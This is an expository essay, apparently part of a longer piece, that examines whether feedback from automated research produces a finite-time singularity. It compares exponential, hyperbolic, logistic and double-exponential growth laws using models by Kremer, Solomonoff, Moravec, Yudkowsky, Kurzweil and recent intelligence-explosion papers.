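# Whether accelerating scientific progress leads to a finite-time singularity, and what can be forecast beyond one

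## The argument from accelerating research and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which research produces tools that speed up further research. These tools include instruments, computers, mathematical methods and, more recently, AI systems that write code and run experiments. If the loop is strong enough, each advance comes sooner than the one before it. Some people conclude that progress will pass every finite level by a definite date, and that nobody can foresee what comes after.

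The argument runs in five steps:

1. Research yields tools and knowledge that make further research faster.
2. The gain feeds back, because the faster research yields still better tools.
3. The time between one advance and the next advance of equal size therefore shrinks.
4. The shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so progress passes every finite level by a definite date.
5. Beyond that date existing models fail, and nobody can say what follows.

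Feedback is common and does not always lead to a singularity. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that better computer chips power the tools that design the next chips, yet this has not produced a singularity. The outcome depends on how fast the intervals between improvements shrink. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes a version of the argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In this version, computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so the infinite series of doublings fits into four years.

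Shrinking intervals between advances produce an asymptote only if they shrink fast enough, and feedback alone does not establish that they do. If the intervals were two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they would shrink toward zero, but their sum would grow without limit. The first thousand advances would take about 15 years and the first million about 29, and there would be no date by which all of them had happened.

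The last step of the argument is also unjustified, because a formula that gives no answer past a certain date doesn't rule out learning about the aftermath by other means. The argument therefore needs separate support for three claims: that progress accelerates, that it grows without bound in finite time, and that the aftermath is unknowable.

### Ulam's report and Good's machine

Discussions of the singularity usually start with *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He did not date the conversation or make clear which of them had used the phrase. He devoted one sentence to the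 subject, with no equation and no claim that progress becomes infinite. Strictly, he made no claim about prediction either, since people could know what will replace a way of life that is ending.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, take von Neumann to have meant a mathematical blow-up like that of 1/x as x approaches zero, while granting that this is a guess. The guess fits the wording poorly, because mathematicians call the blow-up of 1/x a pole and use "essential singularity" for something more erratic. Von Neumann's own essay on the subject, *Can We Survive Technology?*, suggests a more practical concern. He wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of new territory and political room to expand into, and that this room had been its safety margin. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose *The Coming Technological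 Singularity* (1993) brought the word into wide use, also thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. On balance, Ulam's sentence is good evidence that two eminent mathematicians talked about acceleration leading to a crisis, but it doesn't reliably show that they meant anything more exact.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow: a rapid escalation in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under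 control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He also touched on unpredictability, asking of the later machines, which other machines would design, ["who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"]

Good's argument implies a sequence of ever better machines but doesn't specify how long each takes to build or how much better it is. Chalmers makes this clear by restating the argument as premises: there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI that surpasses the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. The conclusion is that superintelligence will exist, which does not imply infinite growth in finite time. Chalmers treats the "speed explosion", in which speed doubles after two years, then one year,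 then six months, as a logically independent idea, because machines could become more intelligent without the design cycle getting shorter, and vice versa. He gets divergence only by combining the two and assuming that both continue for ever, which he says the laws of physics would prevent.

Chan and colleagues describe a current version of the loop in terms of labour. As AI systems get better at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances happening within months or less. Progress could be that fast without the growth curve ever becoming vertical.

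### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Reducing progress to one number, the technology level A, makes it easier to distinguish fast growth from growth with a vertical asymptote. A can stand for the stock of knowledge or for the efficiency of the systems that do research, so each model has to define it. Here A is simply a quantity that starts at 1 and rises at the rate dA/dt.

Under exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the level, and the doubling time is constant. The simplest case is dA/dt = A, with the solution A = e^t. Under hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the level raised to a power greater than one, for example dA/dt = A², with the solution A = 1/(1 − t). Logistic growth starts out like an exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = A·(1 − A/K), with K = 100 in the last column below.

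| Time t | Exponential, dA/dt = A | Hyperbolic, dA/dt = A² | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value | 2.67 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

The doubling times explain the difference. An exponential at level A has to gain another A to double, and it grows at a speed of A, so the doubling time is the same at every level. Going from 1 to 2 takes 0.69 units of time, and so does going from a million to two million. If the speed is A² instead, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve needs 0.5 units to go from 1 to 2, then 0.25 to reach 4, then 0.125 to reach 8. The infinite series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to exactly 1, so every doubling happens before t = 1. At t = 1.1, the formula 1/(1 − t) gives −10, which is not a meaningful level of technology.

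Exponential and hyperbolic growth also differ in their growth time, which is the level divided by its rate of increase. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) notes that the growth time of an exponential is constant, while that of a hyperbola falls linearly to zero at the singularity. For dA/dt = A², the growth time is 1 − t, which is the time left before the singularity.

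Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, which is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Some super-exponential curves have no vertical asymptote, so a falling doubling time alone does not prove that a curve has one.

The logistic column is hard to tell from the exponential up to t = 1, but by t = 10 the exponential is more than 200 times higher. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies the logistic curve to knowledge. If the universe holds a limited number of useful facts, K is the total, and the remaining facts get harder to find as fewer are left. Growth that starts out hyperbolic can level off in the same way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, growth may follow a hyperbola for only a short time and still cover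 an enormous range of capability.

### The date of the asymptote

Squaring A was a convenient choice and nothing more. The general equation is

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε)

where c is a positive constant that sets the pace and ε, the excess exponent, measures how far the power of A lies above one. Divide both sides by A^(1+ε), add up from the starting level A0 at time zero, and for any ε other than zero the result is

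(A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = c·t

Solving for A gives

A(t) = A0·(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), with t* = 1/(ε·c·A0^ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket reaches zero at t = t*, and A grows without bound as t approaches t*. With c, ε and A0 all equal to 1, t* = 1, as in the table. If ε is zero, the growth is exponential. If ε is negative, there is no vertical asymptote, but A still rises forever while its percentage growth rate falls. For example, with ε = −½ and c and A0 equal to 1, A = (1 + t/2)².

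Under this formula, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. For any positive ε that ratio is below one, so the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, t*.

The growth rate at the start is c·A0^ε, so t* = 1/(ε·c·A0^ε). If a technology grows at 10% a year today, the vertical asymptote is 10 years away with ε = 1, 100 years away with ε = 0.1, and 1,000 years away with ε = 0.01. The last curve would look like a plain exponential for generations. Knowing only that ε is positive therefore tells us very little about whether the singularity would fall within anyone's lifetime. The growth law alone doesn't set the date either. Johansen and Sornette explain in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the singularity in such an equation is "movable", meaning that its date depends on the level from which the process starts.

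*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) opens with an older hyperbola, which Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted to world population in 1960, then works through a case in which A is the quality of AI software. It sets ε at 0.39 and starts at a growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it held steady. Because the rate rises with A, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so the next two take roughly 3.0 and 2.3 months. A has risen about 26-fold after a year and about 4,000-fold after sixteen months. Infinitely many doublings would then have to fit into the remaining three weeks, which no real software could achieve, and the paper rightly presents these numbers as an illustration and not as a forecast.

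### Where the exponent comes from

Nothing so far explains why ε should be positive. Most recent work takes the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

E is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort rises. It is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

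If λ = 1, β = ½ and A is growing at 10% a year, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate to 20%. If A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls to 7.1% (10% divided by the square root of two), because the easier ideas have already been found. Growth therefore slows when the number of researchers is fixed. In Jones's account, as Ord relates it, technology kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, and with it the supply of researchers.

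Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A be their efficiency, the amount of research labour that one unit of computing yields. Doubling A then doubles E. With λ = 1 and β = ½, the doubling of E multiplies growth by 2 and the doubling of A multiplies it by 0.71, so growth rises from 10% to 14.1%. The next doubling of A takes it to 20%. If the exponents are swapped, so that λ = ½ and β = 1, each doubling of A lowers growth by the same factor, from 10% to 7.1% and then to 5%. When E is proportional to A, the equation simplifies to dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), so ε = λ − β. The first pair of exponents gives ε = ½ and an asymptote in 20 years, while the second gives ε = −½ and no asymptote.

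Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes such returns as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If λ = 1 and β = ½, then r = 2, so doubling effort once doubles efficiency twice, and only one of those doublings is needed to double effort again. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, under full automation with constant computing power, the model reaches a finite-time singularity if and only if r exceeds 1. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an older estimate of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by about a quarter.

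The ratio r determines whether there is an asymptote, but not when it occurs. Since ε = β·(r − 1), processes with the same r can reach their asymptotes at very different times. Exponents of 1 and ½ give r = 2, as do exponents of 0.2 and 0.1, but from a starting growth rate of 10%, the asymptote is 20 years away for the first pair and 100 years away for the second.

The asymptote depends on the size of λ. Ord presents λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. The illustration by Li and colleagues uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, central estimates from the supplement to Chan and colleagues, so doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 instead and β is unchanged, ε falls from 0.39 to −0.01 and the asymptote at 16.65 months disappears. The model also assumes that research needs only thinking. Epoch AI warns that if progress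 also depends on experiments, and these keep needing as much computing power as before, the simple model overstates the case for a blow-up.

### What "singularity" means

Much of the disagreement over the singularity comes from the word's multiple meanings. Sandberg collected nine from the literature, which describe different growth curves or, in some cases, no curve at all.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | Content | Claim involved |
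|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology | Acceleration |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Acceleration, through feedback |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong loop | Acceleration, through feedback |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level appear | An event, at any speed |
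| Prediction horizon | Nobody can predict the future from present knowledge | Unpredictability |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation | A change of kind |
| Complexity disaster | Rising payoffs and rising instability end in a crisis | A break in the trend |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | Acceleration that ends |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Finite-time blow-up |

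"Singularity" can mean the point at which progress becomes infinite and the curve goes vertical or, on a logistic curve, the moment at which acceleration stops. Two people who agree that "the singularity is coming" may therefore mean opposite things.

In the models that Sandberg reviews, one claim can also hold without another. Machine intelligence could grow at a constant rate and still cause a sudden upheaval as it crossed the narrow range of human ability. Unpredictability doesn't require growth either. Sandberg describes a model of prices in which supply and demand respond to each other in turn, and for some settings small uncertainties about the present increase until forecasts are worthless.

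Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, consider infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Opinion has not shifted since. Ord is not sure that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes the quantity in the equations will actually reach infinity. Nagy and colleagues, who defend hyperbolic trends, take them to mean that the regime must change before the asymptote.

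Some economists have counted the infinity against the equation, and Sandberg cites work that rejects any law of knowledge growth that reaches infinity at a finite future date or starts from zero at a finite past one. Among laws in which the speed of growth is a power of the current level, only the pure exponential passes this test. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect so crude a model to hold for all time, and that physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity as signs of where those theories stop working. He is right that an equation can fit a century well and fail at the end of it. But this defence makes the equation less useful for dating a singularity. If the equation must fail before t*, then t* is only the latest date to which it could hold, and the equation doesn't show what will make it fail or how high A will be by then.

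## The case that accelerating research reaches a finite-time singularity

Defenders of a finite-time singularity usually derive hyperbolic growth rather than assume it. They connect ordinary assumptions about farmland, computers or research teams into a feedback loop, and the resulting growth law has an exponent above one. The case is strongest in this form because anyone who rejects the singularity has to say which assumption fails.

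### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer built such a loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) to explain a million years of population growth. He starts from the fact that the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people will have twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

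The derivation starts with output Y, which depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Output per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as the population grows.

Kremer then borrows an assumption from the economist Thomas Malthus: population rises when output per person is above a subsistence level ȳ and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles where A·p^(α−1) = ȳ, which gives

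p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer's generous estimate of land's share of output, 1 − α, is about a third. With that value, population p is proportional to A³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Finally, people produce ideas. If each person adds g to the growth rate of technology, technology grows at the rate g·p. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is g·p/(1−α), and

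dp/dt = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is the hyperbolic law with ε = 1. A population growing at 0.1% a year is 1,000 years from its asymptote. When it has doubled, it grows at 0.2% a year and has 500 years left. Kremer found that growth rates did rise roughly in proportion to population over most of history, though not in recent decades. The law applies to everyone who can share ideas, so it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

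A finite-time singularity also follows from weaker assumptions. Kremer's population adjusts to new technology instantly, but Sandberg describes a model by Andrey Korotayev in which population moves gradually towards the number that technology can support, and it also blows up. A singularity can also occur if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a constant amount to A instead of a constant percentage, which corresponds to β = 1 in the idea production function. The population growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p, so the power in the growth law drops from 2 to 5/3, which is still above one. More generally, if land's share is a third, Kremer's model blows up whenever β is less than 3λ. This condition is lenient because each doubling of technology multiplies the number of potential inventors by eight.

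The argument is weakest in its assumption that more output leads to more people. Kremer acknowledges that the simple model can't account for the recent fall in population growth. In Kremer's more general version, incomes can rise above subsistence, and if richer people have fewer children, population growth eventually declines. Further progress then no longer produces proportionately more inventors. Machines could make up the shortfall if they could do research and were cheap to copy.

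### Computers that speed up their own improvement

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if money could buy researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observes that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but training the next would cost very little, because one machine can pass its memory to another. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community alone as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on machines. Then

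dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

According to the second equation, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to c, the size of the community working on it. Solomonoff chose a = 0.173 so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Once the machines match the humans, c is 2 and doubling takes two years.

Dividing one equation by the other gives dx/dc = a·c/R, so x = 1 + a·(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting this into the first equation leaves an equation for c alone:

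dc/dt = R + a·(c² − 1)/2

As c grows, the squared term dominates and the curve becomes a hyperbola. At the starting price, spending at R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.62 years at that level of spending, 11.11 years at a tenth of it, and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Solving the equation exactly makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, mainly because a fixed budget buys more each year as prices fall.

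Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If prices kept halving every four years, ten thousand brains' worth would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity around 2036. For those eleven years, he predicted only a community at least a hundred times as large, able to produce a century's worth of discoveries in a year. In his equation, c passes 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the prediction could come true even if the equation failed just short of the asymptote.

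He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, but for those not yet discovered he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

The roboticist Hans Moravec derives the same kind of curve from even fewer assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumes that each unit of knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², and V follows a hyperbola.

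In a third version, people and computers both contribute, so dW/dt = 1 + V. For a long time people do nearly all the work, and the curve looks like an ordinary exponential. It then bends upward and reaches a vertical asymptote, so the loop can begin without full automation.

Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried letting V grow as the square of W, reasoning that more knowledge brings both faster computers and proportionally more of them. The singularity remained until he made V proportional to W. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a general result in which any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, and an exponent closer to 1 only delays it.

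### Faster researchers

Kremer's and Solomonoff's arguments rely on a growing number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's relies on researchers working faster. Yudkowsky (1996) was replying to the economist Robin Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson had suggested that increasing intelligence might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needed to get smarter. If computing power doubled every two years of researchers' own experience, researchers running on the computers would complete the whole series of doublings in four calendar years.

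Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not smartness, and that the claim about doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky partly answers the second objection in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a year of researchers' experience has always lasted one calendar year. The historical record of chip progress therefore fits two hypotheses equally well: a doubling per fixed number of calendar months, or a doubling per fixed number of months of thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky prefers the second because thinking and experimenting cause the progress. That argument is reasonable, but the record can't confirm the premise on which the asymptote depends.

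The essay also distinguishes using computers from running on them. Yudkowsky imagines giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guesses the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, because computer speed isn't the main limit on the engineers' work. If the engineers were software running on the chips, faster chips would speed up everything they did. If they ran at a thousand times human speed and chip progress stalled for what they experienced as ten years, the stall would last less than four calendar days.

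Yudkowsky calls this scenario unrealistic and uses it only to show what strong feedback does to a growth curve. The scenario assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the engineers. If a chip factory took a year to build no matter how fast its designers thought, the intervals between doublings could not keep shrinking. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the original 1996 essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

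Yudkowsky points out that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some work has to happen in sequence. Researchers who work twice as fast, however, get through the sequence in half the time, so there is no loss from duplicated work and λ can be as high as 1. In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff went further and argued that making a machine n times as large would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to communicate mostly by talking. If so, λ would be above 1. He had no measurements to support this, and a large machine could also waste effort exploring the same dead ends repeatedly.

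Kremer's simple model, Solomonoff's equations, Moravec's V = e^W and Yudkowsky's doublings all give growth proportional to the square of the level, because in each of them a given amount of research improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. In the idea production function this means λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. The obvious objection is that finding new ideas takes more research as technology advances.

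### Automated research when ideas get harder to find

The current form of the argument concedes that objection from the start. It applies the idea production function to AI software, with A as the software's efficiency. If AI systems do all the research, then, as Ord sets it out, total research effort is the stock of computers C multiplied by that efficiency:

E = C·A

Substituting this for E gives

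dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the general growth law with c = δ·C^λ and ε = λ − β, so the asymptote appears exactly when λ > β, which is the condition r > 1. This condition can hold even if β is large, meaning that ideas get harder to find very quickly, as long as the growing research effort more than makes up for it.

With the values that Li and colleagues use for illustration, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress accelerates even though each further gain is harder to achieve. Suppose software becomes a thousand times as efficient. A research team of fixed size would then need about 1,070 times as long to double the software's efficiency again. But the AI workforce has also grown a thousandfold, which with λ = 1.40 speeds research up by a factor of about 15,800. The next doubling therefore takes roughly eight days instead of the initial four months, making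 it about 15 times as fast.

With these exponents and a starting growth rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the asymptote t* is 16.65 months away. That growth rate is 0.154 per month, so t* is 1/(0.154·ε), or 6.49/ε months. In the table, ε varies while the starting growth rate and β stay fixed.

| ε | r, with β = 1.01 | Time to the asymptote | Time until A has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
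| 1 | 1.99 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 16.65 months | 15.5 months |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 32.5 months | 24.3 months |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.4 years | 32.4 months |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 54 years | 43.3 months |
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 44.8 months |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | none | 64.6 months |

The last column changes far less than the date of the asymptote. With r at exactly 1 there is no asymptote, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in under four years. Over the next few years, the starting growth rate may matter more than whether the curve eventually becomes vertical.

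The date also depends on how the doubling time is defined, because "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous, as Li and colleagues point out. The asymptote comes after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but after 11.5 months if 4.5 months is the initial growth time. The date depends on computing power too, because c contains C^λ. With λ = 1.40, starting with twice as many computers would bring the asymptote forward from 16.65 months to about 6.3.

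Ord observes that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not strictly of intelligence, because the AI systems become more efficient to run but no better at thinking. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since systems that could also make themselves more intelligent would presumably do so whenever that helped more. This strengthens the case, provided that research has no other bottleneck. The equation has no term for experiments that take a fixed time, and it keeps λ and β constant however large A grows. The derivation shows only what would follow if r were above 1, and whether it is for real AI research has to be measured.

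### Equipment in place of people

An asymptote can appear even if the number of researchers never changes. Sandberg describes a growth model in which research uses equipment as well as people, and a fixed share of economic output goes into making more equipment. Let K be the stock of equipment and L the number of people, and write κ for the exponent on equipment:

dA/dt = B·K^κ·L^γ·A^(1−β)

Here B is a constant and γ is the exponent on people. Better technology raises output, part of that output is saved and invested in laboratories, instruments and computers, and these speed up further research. With L fixed, the model has a finite-time singularity if κ is greater than β, so equipment takes the role that labour had before.

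The two halves of this loop can produce explosive growth together, for example with κ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but neither can alone. If technology stood still, each new machine would add less to output than the one before, and growth would slow. With a fixed stock of equipment, growth would also slow, because new ideas get harder to find.

The equation unrealistically allows a fixed number of scientists to make good use of unlimited equipment. Ten astronomers can make only limited use of a thousand telescopes unless the telescopes can choose their own targets and analyse their own data. The equipment would then be doing the research, as in the automated model. Capital may therefore matter mainly when the two loops are combined. The automated model holds the stock of computers constant, but an economy made richer by better software could build more of them, which would strengthen the feedback.

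### What happens before the asymptote

Like later modellers, Solomonoff took the infinity in his equation as a sign that the equation was breaking down. We can still infer that if the feedback loop is real and keeps its strength, something has to change before t*.

Johansen and Sornette state this most fully, in passages that Sandberg quotes. They fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, economic output and financial data. They interpret the singularity as a "critical point" that signals an abrupt "change of regime", much like a phase transition in physics. They also argue that no further innovation of the familiar kind can prevent the change. Learning to exploit the oceans' mineral wealth, for instance, would only feed the growth that leads to the singularity.

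It is much less clear what the new regime would be. Sandberg describes a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, in which larger cities create more wealth and more innovations per person. A city's growth heads for a finite-time singularity, but the modellers expect resources to run short first, after which the city shrinks and collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the last, so innovations have to come faster and faster. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who argued in 1975 that many technologies had grown hyperbolically, expected the trend to end either in some form of "soft regulation" or in a catastrophe.

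A change of regime could thus be a collapse, a gentle levelling-off or a new kind of growth, and the equation gives no reason to expect one over another. Nor does it determine how high A gets first. In the example with ε = 0.39, software is ten times as efficient after 9.9 months and a million times as efficient after 16.6. If the growth law failed at the tenfold mark, the change would be the end of a software boom, but by the millionfold mark the world would probably be unrecognisable. Both outcomes satisfy the prediction that something changes before 16.65 months. That prediction follows validly from the growth law, but predicting an upheaval also requires evidence that the feedback keeps its strength as A grows by many orders of magnitude.

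### A rule against infinite knowledge

Some growth economists would reject such models before looking at any evidence. In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, Hakenes and Irmen follow the economist Robert Solow in ruling out infinite knowledge in finite time. They also rule out knowledge that starts from zero at a finite date.

The exact exponential is the only power law that satisfies both conditions, so the rule excludes much more than explosions. For instance, ε = −½ gives the curve A = (1 + t/2)², which equals zero two units of time before the start. Hakenes and Irmen themselves found that the standard equations of growth theory satisfy both conditions only in special cases that have probability zero. Because the rule also excludes the ordinary model of diminishing returns, it gives no particular reason to prefer that model to the explosive one.

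Passing the test doesn't make a law believable either. At 2% a year, exponential growth multiplies a quantity by about 10^86 in ten thousand years. Sandberg points out that the volume of space anyone can reach, even at the speed of light, grows only as the cube of time, so growth that depends on material resources can't stay exponential for ever. Solow's premise is surely right about the world, but Sandberg objects that a simple model can be useful without holding for all time. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, away from the singularity. He also remarks that modellers usually seem to choose equations that preclude explosive growth, in which case the absence of explosions from their published results is not evidence against one.

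The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar rule in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He thought the data might justify a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. Sandberg replies that Kurzweil's own model avoids an asymptote only because its computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. He argues that the model would have a finite-time singularity if knowledge fed back into those resources at all. This is slightly too strong, because if resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, growth would follow an equation that Moravec solved in 2003, whose solution is a double exponential with no asymptote.

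## The case that progress can accelerate without reaching an asymptote

Kurzweil's double exponential eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it has a finite value on every date. If technology followed such a curve, progress would accelerate forever without reaching a vertical asymptote. Kurzweil gets this result by choosing a growth law just below the threshold for a blow-up. Ord has since given a stronger reason to doubt the asymptote, which is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes some time. His argument applies to almost any growth law.

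### Kurzweil's growth law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil starts with the speed of computers and the knowledge W of how to build them. If speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed, both grow exponentially. He then adds a network effect. A network with n users is worth something to each of them, and he puts that value at log n, which makes the whole network worth n·log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed n². Kurzweil thinks this too high, because an internet of twice the size would be worth more to him but not twice as much. Applied to knowledge, the network effect gives

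dW/dt = W + W·ln W

The growth rate of knowledge is then 1 + ln W, which rises slowly with W. Once W is large, doubling the growth rate requires squaring W, whereas under dW/dt = W² it requires only doubling W.

A simpler version, dA/dt = k·A·ln A, shows why there is no asymptote. With k = 1, A takes about 1/n units of time to grow from 2^n to 2^(n+1). Each doubling is faster than the last, but the sum of these times is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is a double exponential, in which ln A itself grows exponentially.

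Kurzweil prefers this law for two reasons. He doubts that knowledge could become infinite, which is a reason not to take a hyperbola literally but is not evidence for this particular alternative. He also finds a double exponential in the record of computing power per dollar. The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines has a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. In words, he summarises the trend more roughly as a doubling every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Those three figures lie close to a straight line that reaches zero around 2050, and a doubling time that falls to zero in a straight line means hyperbolic growth. So the data, as he summarises them, fit growth with an asymptote at least as well as growth without one.

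The network effect is also only an analogy, since the value of being connected differs from the rate of discovery. Ord gives a version closer to research, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A·log A.

### The test for a blow-up

Kurzweil's law isn't a power of A, so the excess exponent ε can't settle whether it blows up. A more general test works for any law dA/dt = f(A), as long as f stays positive. At level A, progress moves at speed f(A), so a small climb dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. Adding up all the small climbs gives the time needed to pass every finite level:

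t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

Progress reaches an asymptote, at date t*, if this integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A0. For f(A) = A·ln A, it is infinite, because the time needed to climb from A = e to any higher level A is ln(ln A), which grows without limit. That time grows extremely slowly, though. Reaching 10^100 takes 5.4 units of time, and reaching 10^1000 takes 7.7.

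Moravec solved several laws close to the threshold. All the curves in this table start at A = 1 with the same growth rate.

| dA/dt | Level at t = 0.9 | Level at t = 3 | Level at t = 5 | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.46 | 20 | 148 | none |
| A·(1 + ln A) | 4.30 | 194 million | about 10^64 | none |
| A^1.1 | 2.57 | 35 | 1,024 | t = 10 |
| A² | 10 | no value | no value | t = 1 |
| A·(1 + ln A)² | 8,103 | no value | no value | t = 1 |

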